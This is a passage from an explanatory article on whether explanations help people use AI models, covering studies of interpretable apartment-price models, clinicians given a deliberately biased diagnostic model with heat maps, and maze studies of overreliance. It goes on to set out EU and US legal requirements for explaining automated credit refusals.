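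The AI in those experiments was a neural network. If Rudin's argument is right, people might do better with a model whose calculation they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Participants saw either its formula or a black box, and either a version with two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or one with eight. Everyone got the same information about the apartments and, with few exceptions, the same predictions. For each new apartment, participants in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

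People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so in one sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

The last apartment, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

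Two more experiments suggest why. When participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those with the formula became better at correcting its mistakes. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers think the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight inputs and their weights made larger errors than the other groups who had a model, which is consistent with this explanation.

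These results are evidence against the assumption that a readable model automatically helps its users. They are weaker evidence about its value during development, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public who were working quickly through single cases. The doctors who found the asthma rule and the engineers who corrected the manhole data were experts looking for faults in a whole model. Even with a black box, a bank could copy what worked in the experiments by having officers form a view before they see the score, or by warning them when an applicant is unlike most past borrowers.

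### Doctors with a biased model

Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use explanations well. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help from AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

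The researchers then showed the clinicians predictions from an ordinary model and from a deliberately biased one. One biased version predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
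| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Yet clinicians who saw them were only about two points more accurate than those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so it could be due to chance, and even the top of that range would not have made up for the accuracy lost with the biased model.

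A smaller study found little benefit from heat maps even without a biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the last rise was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement might also have come from looking at the scans again at each stage.

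The same review reports that counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and another method in a study of 118 people who were not medical experts. The study measured how well participants thought they understood the system, how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were. Higher trust would be a drawback if the system were wrong.

### What the averages show

People working with AI often get poor results, whether or not the AI explains itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (2.3 points on a task where scores have a standard deviation of ten points). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents collect new studies and update the calculation, estimates the loss at 0.35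 standard deviations.

AI assistance could still have been useful, because a person with a good assistant can do much better than they would alone and still do worse than the assistant, as in the studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed. The averages also cover many kinds of assistance, so they don't measure what explanations contributed.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with an AI outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is perhaps because people who know a task well are better at recognising bad advice. If so, an explanation is least likely to help where the model is most useful, unless it lets users check an answer they couldn't have found themselves.

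### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations help people make better decisions only if they make the system's answer easier to verify. For example, if a system picks exit B as the way out of a maze and draws the route, anyone can check the answer by tracing the line, because a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall.

The same year, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to study overreliance, which means agreeing with wrong advice. On hard mazes, people who saw the system's route as well as its answer accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. On easy mazes, which people could solve quickly themselves, the route made little difference. So explanations can reduce overreliance when checking them takes much less work than doing the task.

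People could not check the arguments for the logic questions in this way, although the arguments look checkable. Bansal and colleagues had written a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, and tried to keep the style the same. A convincing argument for an answer therefore told participants little about whether that answer was right. Heat maps have a similar weakness, because a network can highlight the correct part of a lung and still misclassify what is there.

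An explanation can help a loan officer check the facts behind a prediction of default, though no explanation lets her verify in advance whether the applicant will default. If the explanation lists two late payments, she can look for them in the records, and she may know that the applicant was in hospital when they were due. This kind of explanation can expose a bad input or a missing fact, but it doesn't show whether the model has given late payments the right weight.

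### What European law requires

The applicant is often the person best placed to spot an incorrect input. In the scorecard example at the start, the applicant lost 1.5 points for high debts and 1.6 for two late payments, and the bank refused her because her total, −0.2, was below zero. If she had made one of those payments on time but it was recorded as late by mistake, her correct total would have been 0.6 and she would have got the loan.

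The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

The credit agency had told the customer that it weighted certain facts about her equally. It had also given her a score that indicated very good credit, although its actual assessment had led the phone company to refuse her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed enough information to check the calculation, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

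The Court of Justice doesn't accept an algorithm by itself as an explanation. The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, including why the real assessment differed from the result it had given her. It can't avoid this by saying that the calculation is complex. In the terms used for post-hoc explanations, the account must be faithful as well as understandable.

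The court thought a counterfactual explanation might be enough. The bank could tell the loan applicant, "With one late payment instead of two, we would have approved your loan." She would immediately know that something was wrong. A chart of SHAP values would be a weaker answer, because the share of a score attributed to a feature isn't the amount the score would change if the feature changed.

However, "With low debts, we would have approved your loan" is also true, since low debts would have raised her total to 1.3, and it wouldn't lead her to the mistake. To find it, she would need to use her separate right to see the personal data the bank holds about her. The court says this right exists so that people can check that their data are correct.

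She also can't tell whether the bank's explanation is honest. The judgment gives her some protection, at least when a company withholds information as a trade secret. The company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. An official with access to the model could then test the bank's counterfactual for her. The judgment also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied people access in trade secret cases.

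The right to this explanation covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank whose loan officers have the final word may therefore still owe the applicant an explanation if they merely approve the model's answers.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. It applies when someone bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The applicant could ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A counterfactual alone wouldn't explain the system's role, so the bank would also have to tell her, for example, that a loan officer had seen her score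 and followed it without independently assessing her application. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, but it depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, so the applicant may be unable to rely on it before that date.

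### What American law requires

An American lender must give its principal reasons for refusing an applicant. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the reasons can be very short. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, accepts "length of residence" without requiring the lender to add that the period was too short. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

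It also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest short are the reasons. Here are invented averages for the scorecard:

| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
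|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Late payments | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Good accounts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 0.4 points short on late payments and 0.3 on debts. Compared with all applicants, she is 1.0 short on late payments and 1.2 on debts. Which shortfall is larger depends on the comparison, just as SHAP values depend on the baseline. It doesn't matter much here, because the bank would probably give both reasons, but a lender whose model had fifty factors could list different reasons depending on the comparison.

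These methods are simple feature attributions. They work for a scorecard because each factor has its own points. A neural network has no such points, so a bank that used one would probably need a method such as SHAP, with a sensible group of past applicants as the baseline. The interpretation allows other methods, but the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

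A counterfactual that might satisfy the European court could fall short in the United States, where a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for its decision. "With one late payment instead of two, we would have approved your loan" omits the applicant's debts, which lowered her score by 1.5 points. Conversely, a notice listing only "late payments" and "debts" could satisfy American law but not the European court, because it wouldn't show how different data would have changed the result, or even that the bank had counted two late payments.

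If a loan officer makes part of the decision, the reasons given to the applicant must reflect that. When an applicant passes the scorecard but the officer refuses the loan, the bank must give the officer's reasons, not an explanation of its model.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its circular on complex models and a second one on AI (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The second, CFPB (2023), covered lenders who picked reasons from a sample form even when those reasons didn't fit. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that a new circular restated lenders' duties in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed. Regulation B still applies either way.

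Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to tell the applicant if it relied on information from outside its own files, such as a credit report. She could then check that source for the wrongly recorded payment. But neither this notice nor a list of the main factors behind her credit score replaces the reasons for the refusal.

Colorado's new law would help the applicant more directly, because it will let customers see and correct the data behind an AI refusal. Banks there must also tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, as Crosman reports. The state's rules also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The applicant would see two late payments where there should be one, even if she learned nothing about how the model weighed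 them. Seeing the data would be less help to someone whose record was correct but who wanted to know whether the bank had treated her fairly. She would need to know how the model used the data, and probably how it had scored other people.
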